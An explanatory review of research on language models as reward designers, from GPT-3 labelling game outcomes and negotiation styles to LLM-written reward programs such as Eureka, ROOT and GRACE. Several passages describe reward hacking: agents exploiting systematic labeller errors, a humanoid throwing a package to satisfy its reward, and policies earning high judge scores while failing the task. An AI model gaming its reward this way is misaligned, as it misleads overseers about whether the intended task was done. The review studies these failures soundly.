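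The researchers listed the four outcomes in the prompt as options A to D, with the actions and rewards for each, and left out the game's name and the story about the drivers. They asked the model which options had the property, told it to think step by step, and began a definition for it to finish, such as "Total welfare is". The answers varied too much in form for a program to read, so the researchers read them by hand and, as in the Ultimatum Game, stored the labels before training. For a baseline, they left the objective out of the prompt and asked only which options the players should select.

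### How 61% of the labels trained an 88% agent

Labelling accuracy averaged 0.61 across the games and objectives, and agent accuracy averaged 0.88. The agent can score higher than its own reward signal because the two scores measure different things.

An answer that included any wrong outcome scored 0 for labelling accuracy. Otherwise, it scored the share of the right outcomes it included. Suppose the language model is asked for the Pareto-optimal outcomes in Chicken and lists only the one where both players swerve. It has found one of the three Pareto-optimal outcomes, so its labelling accuracy is 0.33. The agent receives a reward of 1 for that outcome and 0 for the game's other three outcomes, so it learns to choose the rewarded one. That outcome is Pareto-optimal, so the agent's accuracy is 1.

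If the language model fails to label a good outcome as good, the agent can still find another, because it needs only one. Labelling a bad outcome as good is much more harmful, since the agent looks for whatever earns a reward and may settle on that outcome. A cautious labeller is therefore better for training than a generous one, even if both make the same number of errors.

Agent accuracy was 100% for total welfare and equality and 75% for the other two objectives, equivalent to failing in one of the four games, which gives an average of 88%. Some of this accuracy is due to chance, since an agent choosing outcomes at random would satisfy the objective about 45% of the time with the usual rewards for these games. Agents trained on labels from the baseline prompt reached 54%, even though that prompt's labelling accuracy was only 19%. Naming the objective therefore made a large difference,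 but the 88% average should be compared with about 50%.

An outcome may also satisfy the definition without being what the user wants. In Chicken, a crash leaves both players with nothing, which is an equal outcome. If the language model correctly labels both equal outcomes as 1, the reward doesn't steer the agent away from the crash, even though a user who asked for equality probably wanted the other equal outcome.

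### Did the model know the games or work them out?

Kwon and colleagues also ran a scrambled version, in which they randomly reassigned the rewards to the pairs of actions. In their example, the first option in Chicken changes from 2 points each to 3 points for one player and 1 for the other, and the second option now gives 2 points each. The four pairs of rewards stay the same overall. None of the four objectives depends on which actions produce which rewards, so a model that worked from the numbers would do just as well on the scrambled version.

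Naming the objective improved GPT-3's labelling accuracy over the baseline prompt by 48 percentage points with the regular order and by 36 with the scrambled order. Accuracy was lower with the scrambled order for most of the objectives. Kwon and colleagues suspect that these games appeared many times in GPT-3's training data, usually with the same rewards attached to the same actions. Some of its correct answers may therefore have been memorised.

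A later experiment makes this explanation more plausible. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on finding equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. The model solved all the textbook games that it could recognise by name. On anonymous games with random rewards and two actions per player, it succeeded 34% of the time, even counting the best of four attempts. Adding three solved examples to the prompt lowered this to 10%.

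The task was harder than the one GPT-3 faced, because players often have to randomise between actions and the model had to find the right probabilities. After Nie and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on solved games, it succeeded on every new game of that size. Their results show that good scores on famous games can come from memory, but not that language models are unable to learn the calculation.

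Another possible explanation for the scrambling result is that language models can favour an option because of its place in a list, and scrambling moves the rewards to different places. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) reports that models were less accurate on 180 coordination problems with stated rewards when the options came in random order. Kwon and colleagues' test can't separate the two explanations, because scrambling changes both the familiar pattern and the position of the right answer. In either case, a user can ask about the same outcome in several orders and check that the label stays the same.

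A labeller could also reward the wrong outcome by following its own incorrect definition. GPT-3 correctly defined total welfare, equality and Pareto-optimality, but its definition of Rawlsian fairness was closer to a related idea from game theory, the least that a player could get if the other player maximised their own reward. In Chicken, player 1 does worst in this sense by swerving, since player 2 then drives straight on and player 1 gets 1 point. The Rawlsian outcome is for both to swerve, where the worse-off player gets 2 points.

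The researchers could see this mistake because the prompt made the model write out its definition, which a yes-or-no answer alone would not have shown. But the model sometimes gave wrong labels even when its definition was correct, and Kwon and colleagues attribute much of the remaining error to its uneven ability to apply the definitions it had just given.

Kwon and colleagues also adjusted the prompt's wording on the Battle of the Sexes until the answers were accurate, then kept the same structure for all four test games, including the Battle of the Sexes. They found that presenting the outcomes as a multiple-choice question helped, but an ordinary user might not think to do that.

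Both kinds of game end after a single decision, which made the reinforcement learning simple. In the matrix games, one agent picks an outcome for both players, and training only has to find an outcome labelled 1. In the Ultimatum Game, the label on the outcome directly evaluates the Responder's only action, so agent accuracy closely followed labelling accuracy. A negotiation, however, can involve dozens of moves, and the agent can't tell from a "no" at the end which move was the mistake.

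## Did the language-model reward work for negotiating styles and real users?

For a longer task, Kwon and colleagues used DealOrNoDeal, a negotiation game that Mike Lewis and others introduced in 2017. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have to divide a set of books, hats and balls, with one to four of each. Each agent has its own private values for the items. If they agree on a split within 100 steps, each earns the value of its share, up to 10 points, and otherwise both get nothing.

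At each step, an agent proposes a split, insists on one, agrees, disagrees or ends the conversation. Kwon and colleagues chose these five simple moves over free text because agents that generate free text can produce degenerate dialogue.

Alice first learned by behavioural cloning from recorded negotiations between people, then practised against Bob, a fixed agent trained only on such recordings. If a practice negotiation ended with a reward, the REINFORCE algorithm made all of Alice's moves in it more likely, including the bad ones. But moves that suit the style occur more often in rewarded negotiations, so over many negotiations their probability should increase the most.

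### Four styles of negotiating

In the original game, an agent's reward is the number of points it earns. Kwon and colleagues replaced it with GPT-3's answer to a question such as "Is Alice a stubborn negotiator?" They tried four styles and wrote a reference definition for each. The table's last three columns describe how Alice negotiated after training on GPT-3's answers.

| Style | Reference definition | Alice's points minus Bob's | Alice's moves that were unique | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
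|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | Alice never makes the same proposal twice | 0.17 | 99% | 98% |
| Push-over | Alice gets fewer points than Bob | −2.95 | 82% | 100% |
| Competitive | Alice gets more points than Bob | 2.92 | 74% | 88% |
| Stubborn | Alice keeps making the same proposal | 1.36 | 52% | 82% |

The styles clearly differ in the expected directions. Kwon and colleagues also print one negotiation in each style over the same items: a book, a hat and three balls. Both agents, Alice and Bob, value the hat at 7 points. Alice also values each ball at 1, and Bob values the book at 3. The competitive Alice insisted on the hat and all the balls, and got 10 points. The push-over Alice let Bob have the hat and got 3. The stubborn Alice kept asking for the hat and one ball, while Bob also kept asking for the hat. She finally gave up the ball, but Bob still refused, so there was no deal.

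By its reference definition, that last negotiation was a success. But the working mother in Kwon and colleagues' salary example wants a stubborn agent because she needs a living wage, and an agent that repeats one demand and ends up without a deal would not get her that wage. "Versatile" is just as thin. The push-over Alice made only one proposal before giving in, so that negotiation counts as versatile too. The definitions are themselves proxies for what people mean by these words. (A user who only wants a good price doesn't need a judge of style, because a program can measure the price. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains a negotiating language model on an economic reward of this kind.)

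### A rule inside the examples

Each prompt contained three sample negotiations, produced by an agent trained on the ordinary points reward. Each negotiation had a yes-or-no label and a short explanation, and the three labels were never all the same. Kwon and colleagues stress that they gave GPT-3 only examples of each style and no definitions.

However, the explanations are very close to definitions. In the prompt for "stubborn", the explanation for the "yes" example is "because she repeatedly suggested the same proposal", which is almost word for word the reference definition. The two "no" examples use the same sentence in the negative. GPT-3 therefore had to apply a stated rule to a new case, as with the $3 threshold in the Ultimatum Game, rather than work out what people mean by stubbornness.

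GPT-3 applied the rules well. Averaged over the four styles, its labelling accuracy was 0.90, and agents trained on its labels had an accuracy of 0.80. The supervised baseline, a recurrent neural network trained on the same three negotiations without the explanations, had a labelling accuracy of 0.50, no better than chance, and an agent accuracy of 0.33.

Agents trained on the true reward, which uses the reference definitions, reached 0.84. They differed from the GPT-3 agents by 0.04, which is small compared with the spread of about 0.3 that Kwon and colleagues report around each average, so the two groups did about equally well. Even the agents trained on the true reward fell short of 1 because learning to negotiate is hard. In the competitive style, for example, they failed to reach a deal more often than the agents trained on GPT-3's labels. Without a deal both sides get 0 points, so Alice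 does not beat Bob.

### Equally accurate labels, very different agents

GPT-3 labelled negotiations more accurately than the baseline in three of the styles. For "versatile" the two were about equally accurate, but the agent trained on GPT-3's labels was much better. The baseline reached its accuracy by answering "no" 96% of the time. About 70% of the negotiations during training were not versatile, so a labeller that always answers "no" would be right about 70% of the time but give the agent no information about which negotiations were versatile.

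Suppose 30 of 100 negotiations are versatile. One labeller says "yes" to 4% of negotiations at random. Another says "yes" to 70% of the versatile ones and 30% of the rest.

| Labeller | "Yes" to versatile negotiations | "Yes" to the others | Labelling accuracy | Extra reward for being versatile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always says "no" | 4% | 4% | 68% | 0 |
| Tells them apart, with errors | 70% | 30% | 70% | 0.4 |

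The two labellers are almost equally accurate. But with the first, versatile behaviour receives no more reward on average than any other behaviour, so the agent has no incentive to change. With the second, versatile behaviour receives 0.4 more per negotiation.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this difference, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, affects a common algorithm for training language models with yes-or-no rewards. In the paper's model, the policy improves if the difference is above zero, stays the same at zero, and gets worse below zero. As long as the difference is positive, random errors slow learning but don't change where it ends. Rad and colleagues saw the same threshold when they added errors to the rewards of a language model learning to write Python programs.

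The baseline's few "yes" answers were not necessarily random, so its difference may have been slightly above zero. Even so, its rewards would have hardly varied. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that learning is very slow if the reward barely separates the outputs a policy is likely to produce, even if it ranks them perfectly. Alice trained on 250 sets of items and values, once each. If each set produced one negotiation, a labeller that says "yes" 4% of the time would have given Alice about ten rewards in total. Both papers are about language models, so their results may not apply exactly to Alice, but they make Kwon and colleagues' explanation more convincing.

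A positive difference is not always enough. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty reward signals, points out that a policy can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one. For example, if GPT-3 labelled every use of the "insist" move stubborn, Alice could earn the reward without being stubborn, by insisting on a different split each time.

Kwon and colleagues' experiment with a smaller model also shows that labelling accuracy can be a poor guide to agent accuracy. When they replaced GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) with GPT-2 (1.5 billion), labelling accuracy fell by 15 percentage points on average, but agent accuracy fell by 49. GPT-2's labels were 24 points more accurate than the baseline's, but the agents trained on them were slightly worse. GPT-2 may have output "no" too often or made mistakes that Alice could exploit, but Kwon and colleagues do not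 break down its errors. They expected models larger than GPT-2 to close the gap with GPT-3.

### What an explanation is worth

To measure how much data GPT-3 saved, Kwon and colleagues trained the baseline on increasing numbers of labelled negotiations, half of them positive and half negative. The baseline needed hundreds more to label as accurately as GPT-3 did with three. This is a practical advantage because a user can label and explain three negotiations in a few minutes, but few people would label hundreds.

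Much of the saving probably comes from the explanations, though. The baseline had to discover from labels alone a rule that GPT-3's prompt stated in a sentence. Kwon and colleagues tested this in part by varying the prompt for "stubborn":

| Prompt for "stubborn" | Labelling accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 |
| "Headstrong", "obstinate" or "froward" in place of "stubborn" | 0.91 |
| Different example negotiations | 0.93 |
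| Different explanations, or none | 0.79 |
| Supervised baseline, for comparison | 0.58 |

Kwon and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 can be quite robust to changes in the prompt and that the quality of the explanation matters most. Even the rare word "froward" did little harm, which makes sense if GPT-3 was relying on the stated rule rather than the style's name. The different example negotiations included one set in which Alice was always stubborn and another in which she never was. Neither set contains a contrast to learn from, yet average accuracy barely fell.

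The 0.79 is an average over two plausible sets of explanations and a prompt with none, so some users' explanations could work much worse than others. Kwon and colleagues also ran this test on only one style, stubbornness, which is easy to explain as they define it. A user might find it much harder to explain in a sentence what makes a negotiator considerate.

### Ten users and their own styles

The method was invented for goals that nobody had defined, but only a pilot study with ten users tested it on such goals. The other experiments used reference definitions. In the pilot, each user either picked one of the four styles, without learning how the researchers had defined it, or named a style of their own. Two users chose "versatile", four chose assertive styles such as stubborn, competitive and ambitious, and four chose gentler ones such as polite, considerate and compromising.

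Each user then looked at ten negotiations by an agent trained only to earn points. They selected one that showed their style, one that did not, and a third example of either kind, then labelled all three and explained each label. Kwon and colleagues put these examples into the prompt and trained an agent. For comparison, they trained another agent after swapping every "yes" and "no" in the user's labels. Both agents took part in ten test negotiations, and the user rated how well each agent matched the style, from 1 (least) to 5 (most).

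The agents trained on the users' labels got an average rating of 3.72, and the comparison agents got 1.56 (p < 0.001). Ten people are a small sample, and ratings by the same person are not independent, so this is closer to ten observations than to a hundred. But a gap of more than 2 points on a five-point scale is large and probably real.

The gap shows that the users' labels steered the agents in the intended direction, since reversing the labels produced very different behaviour, but it does not show that users got what they wanted. The comparison agents were trained to do the opposite of what users asked for, so they were bound to get low ratings if the method worked at all. An agent with no particular style might have scored 3, or even 3.7. Kwon and colleagues already had such an agent, the one that produced the example negotiations, but they did not ask users to rate it, or to rate an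 agent trained by the supervised baseline on the same labels.

The rating of 3.72 is therefore the best evidence on whether users were satisfied, and it suggests a fair but imperfect match. The game may explain some of the mismatch. An agent with five moves can't say please or thank you, so it can be polite only by asking for less or agreeing sooner. Even a perfect language model could not have given users an agent that was polite but still bargained hard.

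### Where the 35% comes from

In their introduction, Kwon and colleagues state that the method trains agents more accurately than the baseline "by an average of 35%". This figure matches the average gap in agent accuracy over the three tasks:

| Task | Language-model reward | Baseline | Gap in percentage points | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 0.90 | 0.67 | 23 | 1.00 |
| Matrix games | 0.88 | 0.54 | 34 | 1.00 |
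| DealOrNoDeal | 0.80 | 0.33 | 47 | 0.84 |

The three gains of 23, 34 and 47 average 34.7, so the 35% is a difference in percentage points. As relative improvements, they would be 34%, 63% and 142%.

Kwon and colleagues do not specify which version of the Ultimatum Game they used for this average. The language model and the baseline did about equally well with ten examples, so the 23-point gap must come from the version with one explained example. With the ten-example version, the gap would have been close to zero and the average about 27 points.

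The average also combines two kinds of baseline, a small neural network in the Ultimatum Game and DealOrNoDeal and GPT-3 without the objective in the matrix games. In all three comparisons, GPT-3 received information that the baseline did not (a dollar threshold, the name of an objective, or a rule about proposals). The 35 points therefore mostly measure how much this information helps a model that can read it. That is useful to know because a user can supply the information in a sentence, but it is weaker evidence that a language model can tell what a user wants from a few examples alone.

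### Comparisons that are still missing

None of the experiments compared the method with IRL or with imitation of a particular style. Cloning a style from three negotiations would almost certainly fail, but feature matching might do well on the four defined styles. If the features included the number of repeated proposals and the difference in points, each style would depend on only one feature, and a few demonstrations could show whether the demonstrator wanted more or less of it.

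To choose those features, a designer would already have to know what the style consists of, which is hard for a style like "considerate". A language model therefore plausibly has its biggest advantage over IRL for the styles that Kwon and colleagues tested least.

"Reward Design with Language Models" describes the work as a first step, with a larger user study planned. It acknowledges that the method needs prompt design and that the language model could only read text, and it suggests using models that also take images. It also proposes replacing the yes-or-no reward with a graded one, based on the probability the language model assigns to each answer. It does not list the hand-written parsers among the limits. In DealOrNoDeal the moves are easy to write out as text, but for a robot someone would have to decide which parts of its behaviour to describe.

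The prompts and training code are public, in a repository that Kwon and colleagues last updated in June 2023. The original GPT-3 is no longer available, so anyone who runs the code has to use a different language model, and any better result could be due to that model rather than the method.

### A follow-up with thirty people's own definitions

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, went further in testing goals that nobody had defined in advance. In one study, 21 people judged whether an apple-picking agent was behaving respectfully towards three others with their own orchards. In a second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option harms someone. Each person labelled 50 cases, which the researchers could use to check a language model's labels.

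Blair and colleagues adapted Kwon and colleagues' method as a baseline, with GPT-3.5 as the language model. Participants explained their judgments of four examples in the first study and six in the second. A program chose these examples, whereas users in the pilot had chosen their own. For respectful behaviour, the baseline had a balanced accuracy of 59%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on "yes" cases and the accuracy on "no" cases, so labelling every case "no" would score 50%. In the car study, the baseline's ordinary accuracy was 53%.

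These scores are far below the 0.90 that GPT-3 achieved on the negotiating styles, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The participants' definitions of respect were also much more complicated than "keeps making the same proposal". Together they used 12 features to judge respect. One person considered only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three considered seven features each. Most people combined features with conditions and priorities, and a few explained examples can't convey all of that.

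Blair and colleagues' own method adds a conversation in which the language model suggests which features the person seems to be using and which others might matter, and the person responds. This raised balanced accuracy to 68% in the first study and accuracy to 65% in the second. Some of the gain may come just from giving the language model more text. Participants also labelled the test cases after the conversation, so if the conversation changed their minds, this method had an advantage.

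Several people began with a simple idea of respect, such as staying within boundaries, and revised it after seeing examples that challenged it or features they had not considered. They did not have a finished reward function at the start, so no method could have recovered one then from labels, explanations or demonstrations.

Small neural networks trained on 30 labels from one person matched the adapted baseline on respect, at 59%. In the car study they reached 79%, well above both language-model methods. A language model's advantage therefore depends on the task and on how many labels a person is willing to give. When Blair and colleagues trained a single network on everyone's pooled labels, it scored 77% in the car study but only 48% on respect, because people disagreed more about what respect means.

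Blair and colleagues evaluated only the labels and did not train agents on them. In the apple game, their conversation raised the difference between true-positive and false-positive rates from 0.18 to 0.36. Either signal could eventually train a good agent if the errors were random, but an agent might learn to exploit errors that follow a pattern. Training would also require many labels, and Blair and colleagues warn that querying a language model throughout training can be prohibitively expensive. They mention that the language model could instead write the reward function as code, which is cheaper to run but less flexible.

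## How are rewards now built from descriptions, code and video?

Kwon and colleagues' method queries a language model after every episode, which is practical for a short negotiation game but not for teaching a robot to walk. When Sadikoglu and colleagues trained a simulated robot to trot, each policy needed about 98 million steps. An episode there lasts at most 1,000 steps, so Kwon's method would need at least 98,000 queries per policy. Since 2023, many researchers have instead used a language model to write the reward function as a program. The program runs without further queries and can give the robot a reward at every step, not just a yes or no at the end of the episode.

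### From verdicts to programs

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, chose this approach partly because judging every episode takes so many queries. Their system uses GPT-4 twice for each instruction. GPT-4 first describes the motion in words by filling in a template, then writes code that sets the weights and targets of preset reward terms. A term for body height, for example, has the form

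−w × |h − ψ|

where h is the robot's height, ψ the target height and w the weight. A planner then works out the movements in real time, so the user can watch the robot and correct it. With four instructions, a user got a simulated four-legged robot to stand up and moonwalk. The system handled 90% of 17 tasks, compared with 50% for one that combined ready-made skills.

Preset terms limit what a reward can express. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead has GPT-4 write the whole reward program from an instruction and a description of the robot and objects. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the resulting policies performed about as well as, or better than, policies trained on reward code written by experts. A person can also watch the trained robot and ask for changes. For example, the instruction "lie down" did not specify which way up a four-legged robot should be, so a person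 clarified this with one sentence of feedback.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the revisions too. GPT-4 reads the simulator's source code and writes 16 reward programs, and a policy trains on each one that runs. GPT-4 then receives the best program, with a record of how each part of its reward changed during training, and writes 16 more. After five rounds, the search returns the best program. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed reward functions written by experts on 83% of 29 tasks, but this figure seems to include ties. In their detailed results, Eureka matched or beat the experts on 24 tasks, which is 83% of 29.

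| Method | Model queries | Policies to train | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging every episode | One per episode | One | The prompt and the answers |
| Language to Rewards | Two per instruction | None, because a planner chooses the movements | Weights and targets of preset terms |
| Text2Reward | One per program, plus repairs | One per program | The whole program |
| Eureka | 80 programs per search | Up to 80 per search | The whole program |

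Writing code saves queries, but searching for good code requires training many policies. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, so they may have trained 400 policies for each task. In *RF-Agent*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 512 reward functions per search on their harder tasks, and they acknowledge that the repeated training takes a lot of time and computation. They also found that Eureka's results depend on the language model. On a scale where expert rewards score 1, Eureka averaged 2.00 with GPT-4o and 0.63 with the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

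All these programs need measurable quantities, such as joint angles and the positions of objects. A simulator supplies them exactly, whereas a real robot has to estimate them from its sensors. Eureka also needs a numerical measure of success to rank its policies. Such a measure is easy to provide for opening a drawer, but nobody has one for negotiating considerately.

### What the program leaves out

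Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some goals, such as "walk gracefully", are hard to describe. A trot is easy to describe, because diagonally opposite legs move together. But the language model still has to choose features and weights for it, as Abbeel and Ng did for driving. Suppose a program gives 1 point per step for moving forward at the right speed and 0.2 points for moving diagonal legs together. A robot that moves at that speed while dragging its hind legs already earns 1 of a possible 1.2 points. If it slows down while learning to coordinate its legs, it may lose more than it gains.

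The training statistics for such a robot would show a high reward and good speed. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with Eureka. A simulated humanoid had to stand behind a package and push it gently to a target, but Eureka's reward taught it to throw the package. Because the package reached the target, nothing in the training statistics indicated that Eureka should change the reward.

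Lee and colleagues' own system has GPT-5 watch videos of each policy, score from 0 to 1 how well it follows each part of the instruction, and explain what went wrong before revising the program. On four humanoid tasks, the resulting policies followed the instructions better than Eureka's and succeeded about as often. However, GPT-4.1 rated how well they followed the instructions, and because it is also an OpenAI model, it may miss the same errors as GPT-5.

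### A tree of past experiments

ROOT, the system that Sadikoglu and colleagues published in October 2026, also learns from video, but it keeps a record of every experiment:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes several reward programs from the user's description, and a new policy trains on each.
2. Gemini 3.1 Pro watches each policy from several camera angles and describes how its behaviour differs from the request.
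3. ROOT stores the program, the policy, the measurements and the description together as one node of a tree.
4. Claude reviews the tree in three roles. One proposes a change, another criticises the proposal, and the third decides which earlier program to revise and how.
5. Claude writes the revised program and a policy trains on it from scratch. ROOT adds the result to the tree below the program it revised.

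The search repeats from step 2 until it has used its budget. It can return to an earlier program if later changes make the behaviour worse. Failed experiments stay in the tree, so Claude can avoid repeating them.

On three unusual gaits, the selected policies matched the requested gait an average of 51% of the time with the full system, 11% without the record, and 2% without either the record or the video descriptions.

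### Measured gaits and video scores

Sadikoglu and colleagues evaluated the gaits with two measures, gait accuracy and a video score. Gait accuracy is calculated from the simulator's data and doesn't depend on the reward used to train the policy. For a canter, it is the share of strides with the right three-beat pattern, reduced if the robot falls. For a trot, it is the product of scores for staying up, keeping to the set speed, coordinating the feet and moving smoothly. The video score is the average rating, from 1 to 5, given by three video models that were not used in the search.

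The table compares ROOT with the best of five other methods on each measure. The five include CARD, which revises reward code using feedback from training, and LAPP, which learns a reward from a language model's choices between recorded runs. The trot and canter are for a simulated Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. The other two gaits, crawling sideways like a crab and creeping forwards like a spider, are for a simpler four-legged figure.

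| Gait | ROOT's gait accuracy | Best other gait accuracy | ROOT's video score | Best other video score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 86.8% | 79.6% (Eureka) | 4.67 | 4.67 (Eureka, CARD) |
| Canter | 70.5% | 70.8% (LAPP) | 3.61 | 3.50 (CARD) |
| Crab-crawl | 47.7% | 65.2% (Text2Reward) | 4.44 | 3.67 (Language to Rewards) |
| Spider-creep | 35.5% | 54.4% (LAPP) | 3.89 | 3.89 (LAPP) |

ROOT came first or joint first on the video score for all four gaits, but it has a built-in advantage there because it is the only one of the six methods that revised its rewards to score well with a video model. On gait accuracy, it led only for the trot. It was level with LAPP for the canter and well behind the best method for the other two gaits.

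A robot can also get a high video score despite serious faults. The video models gave the trot produced by Language to Rewards 4.61 out of 5, but its gait accuracy was only 9.8%. LAPP's trot got 3.94 and 0%. Trot accuracy is calculated by multiplying its components, so one bad component can bring it close to zero. These robots may have moved their legs correctly at the wrong speed, but they still failed at part of the task.

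People compared videos of ROOT's policies with those of the other methods for the canter, crab-crawl and spider-creep. Excluding ties, they preferred ROOT in 51–63% of comparisons, depending on the gait, and the low end is close to the 50% expected by chance. Sadikoglu and colleagues suggest that foot contacts don't capture everything people look for, which is plausible, since a crab-crawl also involves keeping the body low. But the comparisons pooled all the other methods, including some with a gait accuracy below 2%, so they don't show that people preferred ROOT's crab-crawl to Text2Reward's.

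ROOT's lead on the trot is also less certain than it looks. The three test runs behind each figure all used the same selected policy, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the whole search were repeated. The researchers also supplied much of the solution. They described which legs move together in a trot and instructed ROOT to include a term for the timing of foot contacts, the most important feature, in every program for this task. The search still had to find a good formula and weights.

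The policy kept its diagonal trot on a physical Go2 robot without further training. Over seven or eight trials per controller, its rhythm was more regular than that of the manufacturer's controller, but the manufacturer's controller kept diagonal legs more closely synchronised on average.

### Rewards that depend on the subtask

Better feedback can't help if the reward function lacks the information an instruction refers to. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026), a simulated household robot moves apples and eggs from a table to a sink. It has to alternate between the two and avoid a stool whenever it is fetching or delivering an egg. An ordinary reward function can't express the alternation rule if the state doesn't record what the robot delivered last. The grid robot that had to keep moving in one direction posed the same problem.

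Qian and colleagues therefore divide the task into subtasks, such as "pick up an egg", and use two reward functions:

- The high-level reward r_H(o⁻, s, o) applies when the robot starts subtask o in state s after finishing subtask o⁻. It can favour an apple after an egg.
- The low-level reward r_L(s, o, a) applies when the robot takes action a in state s during subtask o. It can penalise going near the stool, but only during subtasks that involve an egg.

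GPT-4o writes both as programs from the user's instructions, and the system adds them to existing rewards for completing the subtasks and the whole task. The system discards programs that don't run and policies that don't finish the task. Unlike Eureka, it doesn't need a measure of how well each policy follows the instructions.

For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote ordinary reward functions from the same instructions. Among policies that finished the household task, 63% of those trained with two-level rewards followed every instruction perfectly, compared with 0% of those trained with ordinary rewards. The figures were 69% and 13% in a rescue simulation, and 93% and 10% in a cooking task.

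The cooking task required the robot to chop vegetables in a particular order. An ordinary reward function could express this, but the program had to work out from coordinates which vegetable the robot was chopping, and only one program did this. Two-level rewards can therefore make a reward easier to write even when they aren't necessary. In the other two tasks, a designer could have added the current and previous subtasks to the state instead of using two-level rewards, but both approaches require someone to list the subtasks in advance.

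Thirty people recruited online, 15 for the rescue task and 15 for the cooking task, watched videos and rated from 1 to 5 how well each policy followed its written instructions. For delivering all supplies of one type before starting on another, two-level rewards scored 4.76 and ordinary ones 2.42. For the chopping order, the ratings were 4.47 and 1.70. The ratings differed little for avoiding danger zones while carrying supplies, since an ordinary reward function can depend on whether the robot is carrying something. These ratings are more convincing than a video model's, but participants judged how well the policies followed the researchers' instructions rather than the participants' own wishes.

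### Reward programs inferred from demonstrations

A language model can also write a reward program from demonstrations, without a description of the task. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for inverse reinforcement learning. Given demonstrations and examples of random behaviour, the model writes programs that should reward the demonstrations highly and the random behaviour poorly. GRACE scores each program with the same measure that trains AIRL's discriminator. It then shows the model the states that a program scored wrongly, prompts it for a corrected version, and keeps the best programs. If necessary, an agent trains on the best program, and its runs become new examples of behaviour that should score low.

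Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on 20 levels of BabyAI, a set of grid puzzles with written instructions. GRACE had 8 demonstrations per puzzle and GAIL had 2,000. The table shows how often the trained agents succeeded on five of the puzzles, with reinforcement learning on the true reward for comparison.

| Puzzle | GRACE | GAIL | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 35% | 100% |
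| Open two doors | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Go to a door | 99% | 37% | 74% |
| Open the door that matches the key | 35% | 20% | 79% |
| Move two balls to the right rooms | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GRACE did at least as well as GAIL on all 20 puzzles. It sometimes did better than training on the true reward, probably because the true reward is given only for success, while a reward program can also give credit for progress.

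The comparison with GAIL isn't quite fair. GAIL's discriminator had to learn from images, while GRACE's programs read a table of numbers giving the type and colour of each object. On four simulated robots, with 200 demonstrations for GAIL, the results were closer. With a four-legged robot, GRACE's best score was 6,085 and GAIL's was 5,521. With a humanoid, GRACE's best score was 5,921 and GAIL's was 6,521. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model struggles with the long lists of numbers that describe a humanoid. GRACE also needed about 2,000 model calls for each of these searches.

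Writing rewards as code doesn't remove the ambiguity of demonstrations. In BabyAI, GRACE's programs perfectly separated new demonstrations from random behaviour on every puzzle, including the two-ball puzzle, which no agent solved. For that puzzle, some programs checked only that the agent had picked up and dropped both balls, not where it had dropped them. For the two-door puzzle, GRACE often proposed programs that ignored the order of opening. GRACE counted only the last state of each demonstration as a success, and two open doors look the same whichever one the agent opened first.

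A random agent is unlikely to open both doors in the wrong order, so random behaviour rarely exposes this mistake. Adding one run with the wrong order as a bad example can correct the mistake, but someone has to think of that run or an agent has to produce it by chance. Without it, the choice among programs that fit the examples depends on the language model's prior about what people want.

### What a reader can find in the code

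A person can sometimes spot these mistakes by reading the program. An early BabyAI program gave full reward if the agent stood next to the target or if the target was no longer visible, on the assumption that the agent had picked it up. A later version required the agent to face the target.

Another program, which GRACE inferred from people using a phone's clock app, rewards an agent for setting a timer. It gives full reward once the right digits are on the screen, even if the timer isn't running, and a comment in the code documents this. The program also mistakenly sets the target to 60 seconds when the instruction has no digits, as in "set a timer for half an hour", and no comment documents that.

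A reward written as a program shows more than PARED's named features, because it contains the whole calculation. But people can't always tell from reading a reward function what an agent will do to maximise it, as Booth and colleagues found even with rewards of only four numbers.

Code is also poorly suited to raw images. Sapora and colleagues note that a reward for "navigate to the cat" would need a program that recognises a cat from pixels. They suggest letting programs call trained image models, but part of the reward would then again be a neural network that people can't read.

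### Do model judges adapt to the user?

When a language model judges behaviour directly, it has to apply the user's standards, not its own. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested 24 reward models and language-model judges on this, using written answers. They took 1,097 questions and had language models write four answers to each, varying qualities such as formality, length and technical detail. For each answer, a language model then wrote a request that this answer would suit better than the other three. One request about armed robbery is for a precise legal definition, and another is for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. The judge should score the matching answer highest.

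The most accurate judge chose the matching answer over one other answer 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When choosing among all four answers, no judge was right more than 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Larger models were only slightly better at this task. For example, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters was about three percentage points more accurate at comparing pairs than one with 7 billion.

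The judges' rankings also changed with the wording of the request. Zhou and Li wrote each request in three ways that meant the same thing. When the large Qwen model ranked all four answers at once, it gave the same ranking for all three wordings only 16% of the time. The most accurate judge at comparing pairs, a much smaller model trained specifically to score answers, did so 58% of the time. If a judge's ranking changes with the wording, it rewards different behaviour even though the user wants the same thing.

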